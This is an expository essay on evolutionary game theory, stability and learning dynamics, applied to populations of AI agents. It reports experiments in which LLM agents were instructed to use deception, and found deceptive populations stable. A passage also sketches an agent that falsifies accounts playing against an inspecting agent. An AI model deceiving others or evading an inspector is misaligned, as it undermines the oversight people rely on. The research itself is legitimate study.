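Researchers have begun to put language models into evolutionary competition, usually by measuring how well the models do against each other and then simulating selection. The most common method is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

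Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents write programs to play games for them. The agents could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round and rewrite their own, and the programs could read each other during play. All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, each with one of three instructions: to maximise their score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. Each pairing went through ten rounds of rewriting, and the whole experiment ran ten times.

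The two games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and collect coins. Taking a coin of your own colour earns you 1 point, and taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average scores into a replicator model. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every mixed starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because reciprocal strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to program. They acknowledge that the familiarity of these strategies from the published literature may also have affected the programs.

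The selection included only three types and used a fixed table of scores. The cooperative agents' success therefore does not show how they would fare against a fourth type, or against agents that adapt as the population changes.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each told to maximise its own points, in four games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. It then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeated meetings, the option of letting a mediator decide, and contracts that reward particular actions. It also simulated selection, in which models that did better became more common, to represent users switching to them. The simulation started with an even mix of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. The table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

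| | Even mix | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated meetings | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection reduced the little cooperation there was in the plain games, but made cooperation nearly universal when cooperating could be advantageous. Reputation, where agents change partners but can see their partners' past behaviour, did worse than the other arrangements, with payoffs reaching only 23% to 32%. Tewolde and colleagues didn't simulate selection for reputation. They also note that everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all of these arrangements, so a population that began with mostly defectors might reach a different outcome.

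A model that scored well at first could do badly after selection. In a game where three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund, with contracts available, the cheapest model, Qwen3-30B, had the second-best score in the even mix but the second-worst after selection. The older GPT-4o also lost its place in that run. This can happen when a model earns much of its score from others that then disappear, just as hoarders do well only while there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

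Small populations behave somewhat differently. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. He then simulated populations of 12 agents, in which more successful agents were more likely to replace others, until one attitude took over. He ran each condition 500 times. When populations started with four agents of each attitude, the cooperative agents took over most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

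Some of these results look like drift. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in about 99% of rounds. The cooperative and neutral attitudes each took over in 49% of runs, and the aggressive attitude took over in the remaining 2%. An even split like this is expected if chance alone decides between two types that behave almost identically.

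Aggression won more often in all 12 combinations when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by error. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression won between 12% and 65% of the time without errors and between 52% and 77% with them. This is consistent with the theory, since mistakes can stabilise defection as well as cooperation. However, Zúñiga Bolívar used only one set of 75 strategies for each combination of model and prompt, and another set might give different figures.

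### When models depart from the evolutionary prediction

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't affect whether a strategy meets the two ESS conditions, because both only compare payoffs. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether it changes how language models play. Five models each played against themselves in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, in five languages, with the payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20 cooperated 27% of the time at one scale and 91% at another. The other four models' cooperation rates varied across scales by 8 to 24 percentage points.

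Han and colleagues compared this with a simulated population of 100 agents that imitate others who do better. Larger payoffs strengthen selection in such a population, and agents that always defect became more common as payoffs grew, making up 45% to 100% of the population at payoff factors of 0.25 and above. At those factors, only 26% to 31% of the models' games resembled always defecting. Across all factors, that share fell as payoffs grew, contrary to the prediction, and Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano accounted for most of the fall.

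The result makes it harder to predict reliably which agents will spread, since a language model that cooperates over small sums may behave differently over large ones. It doesn't refute the evolutionary model, because the language models weren't under selection, so their scores didn't affect how common they became.

It also shows that editing an instruction file can have unpredictable effects. Each prompt had a line calling the model either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 235B and Grok cooperated more when the line called them selfish, at every payoff scale, and Han and colleagues don't know why. At factors of 0.25 and above, the difference for Qwen was 68 percentage points.

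### Selection outside the simulations

Selection among deployed agents probably works roughly as it does in these models. Users can switch to agents that serve them better, and operators can copy instructions that work. But people also choose software for its price or speed, or because it came with their phone, so the agents that do best in a game may not be the ones that spread. Finding out how closely spread follows payoff would require measuring real agents replacing each other, which none of these experiments did.

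In practice, newcomers may also not be rare. Suppose everyone uses agents that hunt the stag, and a developer that supplies 40% of them releases an update that makes its agents catch hares. The remaining stag hunters average 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, while the hare catchers get 3. Hunting the stag is still an ESS, but it resists newcomers only when they make up less than 25% of the population, and this update switched 40% at once.

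## When does behaviour return after a small push?

If the developer's update had switched only 10% of the agents to hunting hares, the remaining stag hunters would have averaged 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, more than the hare hunters' 3. The agents that switched would have had a reason to switch back. The update rule determines whether they do, how long it takes and how far the population strays in the meantime, and the definitions of a Nash equilibrium and an ESS don't specify that rule.

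An update rule usually has rest points, meaning states that it leaves unchanged. Write x* for a rest point, x(t) for the state at time t, and |x − x*| for the distance between a state and the rest point. Two definitions of stability are standard:

- A rest point is Lyapunov stable, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, if the system stays near it whenever it starts close enough. In symbols, for every distance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that if |x(0) − x*| < δ, then |x(t) − x*| < ε at all later times.
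- A rest point is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and x(t) also approaches x* from every starting point that is close enough.

A marble at the bottom of a frictionless bowl is Lyapunov stable. If you nudge it, it rolls back and forth forever but never climbs higher than the nudge took it. With friction, it comes to rest at the bottom again, so it is asymptotically stable.

The second definition needs both conditions because a system can return to a rest point without staying near it. In an example from the University of Pisa's *Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, a point moves anticlockwise round a circle at speed 1 − cos θ, where θ is its angle from the rest point. After a small clockwise push, the point moves slowly back, but after an equally small anticlockwise push, it travels all the way round the circle before it returns. A market that crashed after every small shock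 before recovering would behave similarly.

### The stag hunt in motion

Taylor and Jonker (1978) gave the ESS an explicit update rule, the replicator dynamics used in some of the simulations with language models. In symbols, if x_i is the share of the population that follows strategy i, then

rate of change of x_i = x_i × (payoff to strategy i − average payoff).

The replicator equation is still the most widely used equation in the field, according to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025). It doesn't require births and deaths. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that the same equation results if agents occasionally look at another agent at random and, when that agent is doing better, copy it with a probability proportional to how much better it is doing.

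In the stag hunt, let x be the share who hunt the stag. They average 4x, hare catchers get 3, and the average over everyone is 4x² + 3(1 − x). The share therefore changes at the rate

x[4x − 4x² − 3(1 − x)] = x(1 − x)(4x − 3).

This rate is zero when x is 0, 3/4 or 1. At x = 0.9 it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.054, so stag hunting spreads, and at x = 0.7 it is −0.042, so stag hunting declines. Both pure states are therefore asymptotically stable. A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system ends up at that state, and x = 3/4 is the boundary between the two basins. The population would recover from an update that switched 10% of the stag hunters, because it would still be in the upper basin, but the 40% update moved it into the lower basin.

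### Eigenvalues and Lyapunov functions

Most systems have too many variables to check by looking at the sign of one rate, so mathematicians rely on two general tests.

One method replaces the update rule with a straight-line approximation near the rest point. In the stag hunt, the slope of x(1 − x)(4x − 3) is −12x² + 14x − 3, which is −1 when everyone hunts the stag (x = 1), −3 when everyone catches hares (x = 0), and 3/4 at the boundary between them (x = 3/4). A small deviation grows or shrinks roughly as e^(λt), where λ is the slope. Deviations therefore halve about every 0.69 units of time near all-stag and about every 0.23 near all-hares, and double about every 0.92 near the boundary.

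With several variables, the slopes form a matrix whose eigenvalues play the role of λ. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part gives the rate of growth and its imaginary part means that the system circles as it moves. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to a textbook on control, explains that a linear system is asymptotically stable if and only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive one. The same test works close to a rest point of a nonlinear system, but if the largest real part is exactly zero, the linear approximation may not show whether the point is stable.

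Eigenvalues describe only what happens close to the rest point. Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021), in *Resilience of Dynamical Systems*, point out that such measures aren't designed to find the largest disturbance a system can absorb. For example, if we multiply every payoff in the stag hunt by ten, the population recovers from small pushes ten times as fast, but the boundary stays at 3/4, so the size of the basin, which is one measure of resilience, doesn't change.

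The other test uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else nearby. If V never rises along any path, the rest point is Lyapunov stable. If V falls along every path outside the rest point, the point is asymptotically stable. For a marble in a bowl, V can be the marble's energy.

A Lyapunov function can show that a rest point is stable when the eigenvalues can't. In an example from University of Waterloo course notes, x changes at rate −y − x³ and y at rate x − y³. The eigenvalues at the rest point (0, 0) are i and −i, whose real parts are zero. The squared distance from the rest point, V = x² + y², changes at rate 2x(−y − x³) + 2y(x − y³) = −2x⁴ − 2y⁴. This is negative everywhere except at (0, 0), so the rest point is asymptotically stable. Without the cubic terms the eigenvalues would be the same, but V would stay constant and the system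 would circle forever. The difficulty is finding V, since there is no general recipe for it.

### A push that the system never forgets

In rock-paper-scissors, the population circles like this. Suppose each agent in a large population sticks to one option, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. If shares r, p and s of the population play rock, paper and scissors, then rock players average s − p, paper players r − s, and scissors players p − r. The average over everyone is 0, because each win is someone else's loss.

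These three payoffs are also the three shares' proportional growth rates. They add to zero, so the product r × p × s never changes. The product is largest when the shares are equal, at 1/27, or about 0.0370. If a disturbance moves the population to 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, the product drops to 0.036 and stays there. The population then circles the even mix in a closed loop, with rock's share swinging between 40% and about 27%.

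A smaller push produces a smaller loop, so the even mix is Lyapunov stable. It isn't asymptotically stable, because the population never settles back to it. The gap between 1/27 and r × p × s is a Lyapunov function that stays constant along each loop.

The loops depend on wins and losses cancelling exactly. A theorem in Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey shows that the population spirals in to the even mix if the gain from a win is larger than the loss from a defeat. If the gain is smaller, the population spirals outwards until rock, paper and scissors each almost take over in turn. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, calls a game stable only if small enough changes to its payoffs leave the overall pattern of paths the same. Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors fails this test, although its rest point is Lyapunov stable, because an arbitrarily small change to the payoffs can turn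 the loops into spirals.

Tit-for-tat populations are also only Lyapunov stable. As long as nobody hoards, replicator dynamics doesn't reverse a drift towards unconditional cooperators, so small pushes can add up until hoarders are able to spread.

### How the definitions fit together

Hofbauer and Sigmund set out the "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory", which relates Nash equilibria to replicator dynamics. (It is a different result from the folk theorem about repeated games.) For a single population whose members meet at random in pairs:

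- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium.

The third of these holds because, at a rest point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, some absent strategy would earn more than the population average. A few newcomers using that strategy would multiply and move the population away from the rest point.

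Every strict equilibrium is an ESS, and every ESS is asymptotically stable. The proof of the second claim uses a Lyapunov function based on the product of the strategies' shares, each raised to the power of its share at equilibrium. This product rises along every path near an ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, it is the cube root of r × p × s, which stays constant, so the even mix isn't an ESS.

The implications therefore form a one-way chain. Here, a population of agents that each play a fixed strategy counts as an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if a single agent randomising over those strategies in the same proportions would be playing an ESS.

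| A state that is | is always | but the reverse fails for |
|---|---|---|
| a strict Nash equilibrium | an ESS | half the agents insisting on the aircraft |
| an ESS | asymptotically stable | Zeeman's game (below) |
| asymptotically stable | Lyapunov stable | the even mix in rock-paper-scissors |
| Lyapunov stable | a Nash equilibrium | three-quarters hunting the stag |
| a Nash equilibrium | a rest point | everyone booking one table, once only |

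The last row reflects a limitation of replicator dynamics. If everyone books one table, there is no hoarder to copy, so hoarding can't begin. A single hoarder would be enough for hoarding to spread.

Zeeman's game has three strategies. The payoffs go to the agent that chooses the row.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Play 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
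| Play 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When the population is evenly split, every strategy earns an average payoff of 2/3, so the even mix is a rest point. Its eigenvalues, (−1 ± i√2)/3, have negative real parts, so the population spirals back after a small push. But the even mix isn't an ESS. Against the mix, a newcomer that always plays strategy 1 does as well as the mix itself. The tie-break compares their payoffs against the newcomer, where the newcomer gets 0 and the mix gets −4/3.

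Zeeman explains why the population recovers anyway. Extra agents playing strategy 1 have a slight advantage at first, but they also cause strategy 3 to spread, because they lower the population's average payoff by more than they lower strategy 3's. The spread of strategy 3 wipes out their advantage, and strategy 2 then spreads at the expense of strategy 3. The ESS test considers one type of newcomer at a time, so it leaves out how the other types respond. It therefore misses this population's ability to recover, just as it missed a weakness in tit-for-tat.

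The game has a second asymptotically stable state, in which everyone plays 1. Zeeman notes that the equations also describe chemicals that help or hinder each other's production. The order in which three such chemicals were added would determine whether the lasting mixture contained all three or only one remained.

In games with only two strategies, a state is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the folk theorem extends beyond the replicator equation to any imitation rule under which strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates.

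The answer changes if the agents belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) shows that, for any number of separate populations, a state is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in the contest over the aircraft, each government's agents meet only the other government's agents. If 51% of the first government's agents insist, the second government's agents do better by giving way, which makes insisting more profitable for the first. In the end one side always insists and the other always gives way. The half-and-half mix is therefore unstable with two populations, although it is asymptotically stable with one population and the same payoffs.

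### Agents that are stable alone and unstable together

Suppose two rival shops each use an agent to set a price. Let x be how far the first agent's price is above the level its owner wants, and y the same for the second. Left alone, each agent corrects its errors at rate 1, so x changes at rate −x and an error halves about every 0.69 units of time. But each agent also reacts to the other's price, with strength a:

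- x changes at rate −x + ay.
- y changes at rate −y + ax.

Adding the two equations shows that x + y changes at (−1 + a) times its own size, and subtracting them shows that x − y changes at (−1 − a) times its own size. These two multipliers are the eigenvalues. The difference between the prices always shrinks, but the sum shrinks only if a is less than 1.

If a is 0.5, the pair recovers from a shared error at half the speed of an agent on its own. If a is 1.5, the error grows at rate 0.5. Prices that both start one cent too high will be a dollar too high after about 9.2 units of time. (They won't grow forever, since customers would leave, but a linear model covers only the beginning.)

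If a tester held one agent's price at its target, the other agent would correct every error, whatever the value of a, so both agents would pass. Neither agent is disloyal to its owner, and making them more loyal wouldn't help unless it also made them react less strongly to each other or correct errors faster.

Stability depends on the pattern of the agents' reactions as well as their strength. If the first agent follows the second's price while the second moves away from the first's, the eigenvalues are −1 ± ai, where a is the strength of the reactions. The prices then oscillate, but the errors die out however large a is.

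### How many components can a random system have?

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked what happens when there are many components instead of two. In his model, each component damps its own deviations at rate 1, and randomly chosen components affect each other with random strengths that are as likely to be positive as negative. Let S be the number of components, C the fraction of possible links that exist, and σ the standard deviation of the strengths. When S is large, the system is almost certainly stable if

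σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if σ√(SC) is greater than 1.

This is because each component receives about SC influences. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane, centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC). Once the radius exceeds 1, some eigenvalues have positive real parts.

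Suppose the interaction strength σ is 0.2 and half of all pairs have a link. The threshold is then S = 1/(0.2² × 0.5) = 50. With 25 components the radius is about 0.71, so the system recovers from small pushes, but with 100 it is about 1.41 and the system doesn't recover. To stabilise 100 components, a designer could more than halve the number of links or reduce the interaction strength to below about 0.14.

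This result conflicted with some ecologists' view that more species and more links between them made an ecosystem more stable. The main objection to applying it is that real networks are not random. When one species eats another, the eater gains and the eaten loses, so the two effects have opposite signs, as they did for the pricing agents whose errors always died out. If every link in May's model worked this way, with normally distributed strengths of the same typical size, the threshold would rise from 50 components to about 380. Ecosystems have also had a long time to lose species that couldn't persist together, so the ecosystems we observe are a selected sample.

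The objection is correct, but it doesn't imply that real systems are safer than random ones. If every link had a strength of +0.2, each component would push its neighbours in its own direction, the effects wouldn't cancel, and the threshold would be only about ten. Groups of AI agents might well be closer to this case than to a food web, because copies of the same model are likely to react to an event in the same way. May's formula is most useful as a baseline, and anyone applying it to deployed agents would first have to measure how they react to each other.

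A system that crosses the threshold won't stay at that rest point, but it won't necessarily collapse entirely. It may move to another rest point, possibly with fewer components.

### Why a shared payoff helps, and where it can lead

When all agents share one payoff, the gap between the highest possible payoff and the current one can serve as a Lyapunov function. Suppose the agents take turns, and each changes its choice only if that raises the payoff. Every change then shrinks the gap, so the agents can never return to an earlier combination of choices. If there are finitely many combinations, they must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the payoff by changing its choice alone.

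But the gap needn't fall to zero. Take the two agents that choose between standards A and B, where people gain 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose they start with different choices, so either agent can improve the outcome by switching. If the agent on B moves first, it switches to A and people gain 10. If the agent on A moves first, it switches to B and people gain only 5, and neither agent will move again.

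The same thing happens in a large population. If a share x of the population chooses A, replicator dynamics changes x at the rate x(1 − x)(15x − 5), so the boundary between the basins is at 1/3. A population that starts with 40% on A ends with everyone on A, and one that starts with 30% on A ends with everyone on B. The average payoff rises throughout in both cases, from 3.4 to 10 in the first and from 3.35 to 5 in the second. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in two-player games with a shared payoff, a state is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the average payoff, where every small change lowers the payoff, even if another state has a far higher one. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* extends the result that the average payoff rises to games with more players.

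Faithful agents have no such guarantee. If 70% of the hunters start out hunting the stag and each cares only about its own household, the average payoff falls from 2.86 to about 2.44 as they switch to hares, then recovers only to 3. If hunters instead count both households' food and copy whichever choice provides more of it, the boundary above which they all end up hunting the stag drops from 3/4 to 3/8, so a population that starts at 70% reaches that outcome. Alignment with human welfare therefore enlarges the basin of the better outcome in this game, though a population that starts below 3/8 still ends up hunting hares.

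Sharing a payoff doesn't make every rest point stable either. Suppose the two pricing agents share the payoff axy − x²/2 − y²/2, and each keeps adjusting its own price in whichever direction raises that payoff. This produces the equations above. When a is greater than 1, moving both prices equally in the same direction away from the rest point raises the payoff, so the agents keep moving away from it. Whether this is good for anyone else depends on whether the payoff accounts for their interests.

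The argument that a shared payoff can only rise also requires agents to move one at a time or in small enough steps. If two agents on different standards keep switching at the same moment, they will never match.

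## Do agents that keep learning settle down?

Suppose two agents share a payoff of 10 if both choose standard A and 5 if both choose standard B. If they start on different standards and each switches every day to the best reply to the other's last choice, they swap standards forever and earn 0, even though they want the same thing.

Several changes to the update rule would fix this. The agents could take turns, as the radio operators could. Or each could toss a coin each day to decide whether to switch. There is then a 50% chance each day that exactly one of them switches, so they match after two days on average, though they are as likely to end up on B as on A. They could also adjust gradually. Suppose the first agent chooses A 90% of the time and the second chooses it 10% of the time. For the second agent, A is then better than B by 8.5 (9 against 0.5), while for the first, B is better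 than A by only 3.5. If each agent shifts its probabilities faster when the gap is larger, the second moves towards A faster than the first moves away from it, and both end up on A.

Taking turns also helps agents settle down in many games where their payoffs differ. In a potential game, a single number changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever agent changes its choice. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) builds on Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's 1996 theorem about such games. If agents change their choices one at a time, and only when they gain more than some fixed minimum, they always reach a point where none can gain more than that minimum.

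The number that rises doesn't have to measure anything good. In the one-off booking game, it is the number of hoarders, because an agent gains 1 by starting to hoard, whatever the other agent does. So the theorem guarantees that both agents will settle on hoarding.

### Learning without regret

Most learning algorithms use more than yesterday's result. Researchers often judge them by regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by always choosing the single option that turned out best. The agents that keep swapping standards have high regret. Each one's partner chose A half the time, so always choosing A would have earned an average of 5 a day instead of 0. A learning rule is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the other agents do.

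The best-known family of such rules is "follow the regularized leader". The agent scores each option by the total it would have earned so far. It plays higher-scoring options more often, with a penalty that stops it from switching entirely to the leader as soon as it pulls ahead. One version plays each option in proportion to e^(0.1 × score), so an option that is ahead by 10 points gets played about 2.7 times as often as its rival. The continuous-time form of this version is the replicator dynamics, with probabilities in place of population shares.

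In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) note that the total regret of these rules grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Playing 100 times as many rounds therefore cuts the upper bound on average regret to a tenth.

If all agents learn this way, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent could have done better by committing to one option throughout. Such a pattern can be much worse than a Nash equilibrium, so the summary people sometimes give, "no-regret learning converges to equilibrium", can mislead. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) points to games where the pattern can consist entirely of options that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

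The guarantee also applies only to the agents' average play. In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Under continuous-time versions of these learning rules, the agents circle that equilibrium without getting closer, and under round-by-round versions they move away from it. Their average play can look even while each agent swings between choosing heads nearly always and nearly never.

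### Cycles and chaos

In 1964 Shapley described a game in which even the averages never settle. Each agent chooses 1, 2 or 3. The first agent gets a payoff of 1 if the choices match, and the second gets a payoff of 1 if its choice is one step ahead of the first's, counting 1 as the step after 3. All other payoffs are 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to choose each number with equal probability, which earns each of them 1/3 on average.

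In fictitious play, each agent makes the best reply to the mix of choices the other has made so far. If both start on 1, the second agent moves to 2, the first follows it there, the second moves on to 3, and so on around the cycle. But an agent switches only once the other's new choice has outweighed its past ones. This takes longer as past choices accumulate, and each run eventually lasts about 47% longer than the one before. Each agent's average payoff keeps swinging between about 0.41 and 0.59, so both do better than at the equilibrium.

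Other learners never settle into a repeating cycle. A system is chaotic if tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially while the system stays within bounds, which makes long-range prediction practically impossible. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos in a model of two agents learning to play rock-paper-scissors. Depending on the starting point, the agents' strategies either followed a regular pattern or varied chaotically.

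Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied learning in games with randomly generated payoffs and found fixed points, cycles and chaos. When the agents had many options, the range of learning settings that led to a stable fixed point shrank towards zero as the number of agents grew. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) take such findings to mean that chaos is a fundamental characteristic of learning among many agents.

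That claim may be too strong for real systems. Random payoffs are a useful baseline, as random links were in May's model of ecosystems, but real games have structure. In a potential game, for example, agents that improve one at a time settle down no matter how many there are.

### Only strict equilibria attract these learners

Flokas and colleagues proved that under continuous-time versions of "follow the regularized leader", only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, so for these rules the two properties coincide in almost all games, with exceptions that depend on exact ties between payoffs. The result extends the one for replicator dynamics with separate populations, under which agents competing for an aircraft don't stay at an even mix of insisting and giving way.

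The proof relies on the agents' running scores. How fast an option's score rises depends on what the other agents are doing, but not on the agent's own scores. So as a cloud of starting points moves through the space of possible scores, it can stretch and bend, but its volume never changes. An equilibrium in which every option gets some use corresponds to fixed gaps between the scores. To attract all nearby starting points, it would have to shrink the cloud of gaps to a single point, which is impossible because the volume of that cloud can't change either. At a strict equilibrium, the leading option's score pulls ahead without limit, so the cloud can move outwards forever at the same volume while the probabilities of the other options approach zero. Mixed equilibria that leave some options unused need a longer argument.

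In the stag hunt, for example, each hunter goes for the stag with probability 3/4 at the mixed equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, if both become slightly more likely to hunt the stag, the deviation grows at rate 3/4. If one becomes slightly more likely and the other equally less likely, the deviation shrinks at rate 3/4. The expansion in one direction exactly cancels the contraction in the other, so the equilibrium can't attract all nearby states.

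Giannou and colleagues proved a similar result for algorithms that learn in separate rounds from imperfect information. A bidder in an auction, for example, may see only its own result, whereas a commuter with a navigation app can see how long other routes would have taken. The bidder can estimate the missing payoffs by dividing each payoff it receives by the probability that it would choose that option. If it chooses an option 10% of the time and the payoff is 3, its estimate for that option is 30 when it chooses it and 0 otherwise, which averages out at 3.

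Giannou and colleagues found that the same equilibria are stable even though these estimates are very noisy. If agents start close enough to a strict equilibrium, they stay near it and converge to it with a probability as high as you like. This holds only for strict equilibria, and it requires the agents' step sizes and random exploration to shrink on a suitable schedule.

The theorem covers only starting points near an equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that learners starting elsewhere will reach one. It also applies to bad equilibria, since both hunters catching hares, both agents choosing standard B and both agents hoarding tables are all strict equilibria.

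Some games, including matching pennies and Shapley's game, have no strict equilibrium, so these learners have no stable resting point in them. This matters for Zuckerberg's hope that agents will check each other. An agent that decides which accounts to inspect and one that decides which to falsify are playing something close to matching pennies. Each does best by being unpredictable, and as they learn each other's habits they are likely to keep changing their strategies.

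### Could any learning rule always reach equilibrium?

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2003 that no uncoupled learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if an agent's updates don't depend directly on the other agents' payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops that restriction and considers any continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the agents' current mixes of options, including one designed by a central planner who knows all the payoffs.

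For their result, Milionis and colleagues count an update rule as converging in a game if its chain recurrent states are exactly the game's Nash equilibria. A state is chain recurrent if the system can start there, follow its update rule with occasional nudges, and return, however small the nudges have to be. Rest points and cycles are chain recurrent, and so are the states that a chaotic system keeps revisiting. The mathematician Charles Conley proved that every system of this kind has a function that falls along its path wherever the state isn't chain recurrent, so the system always ends up among the chain recurrent states.

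They prove that no rule converges in the following game by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. The first payoff in each cell goes to the agent that chooses the row.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Play 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Play 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are Nash equilibria. When both agents play 1, the column agent would get the same payoff from playing 3, so it can shift gradually from 1 to 3, and every mix along the way is also an equilibrium. The row agent can then shift from 1 to 2 without lowering its payoff. After six such shifts the agents are back where they began, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

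The set of all possible mixes, however, is a solid block without holes. If every starting point flowed to the loop, the rule would gradually deform this block into a shape with a hole. A continuous rule can't do this, just as you can't pull a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it. So some starting points never reach the loop.

However, this game depends on exact ties, and almost any small change to its payoffs would break the loop into separate equilibria. Milionis and colleagues show that a converging rule does exist for every game without such ties. The rule moves the agents straight towards one chosen equilibrium, slowing to a stop at any other equilibrium on the way. It isn't much use as a theory of learning, because the agents need to know the equilibrium before they start.

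Milionis and colleagues found that the impossibility persists even for approximate equilibria, where agents may fall short of their best reply by up to about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. This result also holds for games with slightly different payoffs, so it doesn't depend on exact ties. But the theorem still doesn't cover rules that use randomness or remember past play, and Hart and Mas-Colell have described a random rule that almost certainly reaches approximate equilibria.

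Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the theorem also depends on its demanding definition of convergence. If every path only has to end at some Nash equilibrium, agents can meet that requirement in every game, including the one with the loop, by moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium. They argue that the real obstacle is computation. Finding a Nash equilibrium is the standard hard problem in a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that any fast algorithm can solve it in all games.

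This makes it hard to compute even one step straight towards an equilibrium. If agents could quickly compute the step's direction, they could find the equilibrium by searching along a line in that direction. Biggar and colleagues show that this search is fast, so a fast way to compute the direction would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. They also construct a more elaborate rule under which agents move towards different equilibria from different regions. A fast way to compute its steps would imply, just as surprisingly, that every problem in the much larger class NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

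Biggar and colleagues conjecture more generally that if any rule that ends at a Nash equilibrium in every game had steps that were quick to compute, there would be a fast way to find equilibria. They have proved a weaker result for rules that come with an easily computed Lyapunov function. The full conjecture is still open. It is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps could need so many of them that following it would take too long to be a fast method.

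Economists have often defended Nash equilibrium by saying that players will eventually reach it. These results don't show that any particular group of agents will fail to, and in many games equilibrium is easy to reach. But the defence needs evidence about the particular game and learning rule, because nobody knows of a practical rule that reaches equilibrium in general.

### Sink equilibria

Another response is to stop assuming that play must end at a Nash equilibrium. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses sink equilibria, which Michel Goemans and colleagues introduced to study how much selfish behaviour harms a group. They are defined on a diagram that shows every combination of the agents' options. An arrow runs from one combination to another if a single agent can make the change without doing worse. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations where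 following the arrows can lead from any one to any other, but never out of the set.

A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink with one member, so the stag hunt has two sinks. Matching pennies has one sink containing all four combinations, because some agent always wants to switch. Every game has at least one sink equilibrium, even if the agents never randomise. Hakim and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Biggar and Iman Shames that connects sinks to the chain recurrent states of replicator dynamics and so to where play ends up.

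Hakim and colleagues also calculate how likely play is to end in each sink. They let play move along the arrows at random, with each move's probability proportional to the switching agent's gain. If two agents that share a payoff start on different standards, one can gain 10 by switching to A and the other can gain 5 by switching to B, so the pair ends up on A two-thirds of the time. This method predicts how often each outcome occurs, whereas listing the Nash equilibria shows only that both are possible.

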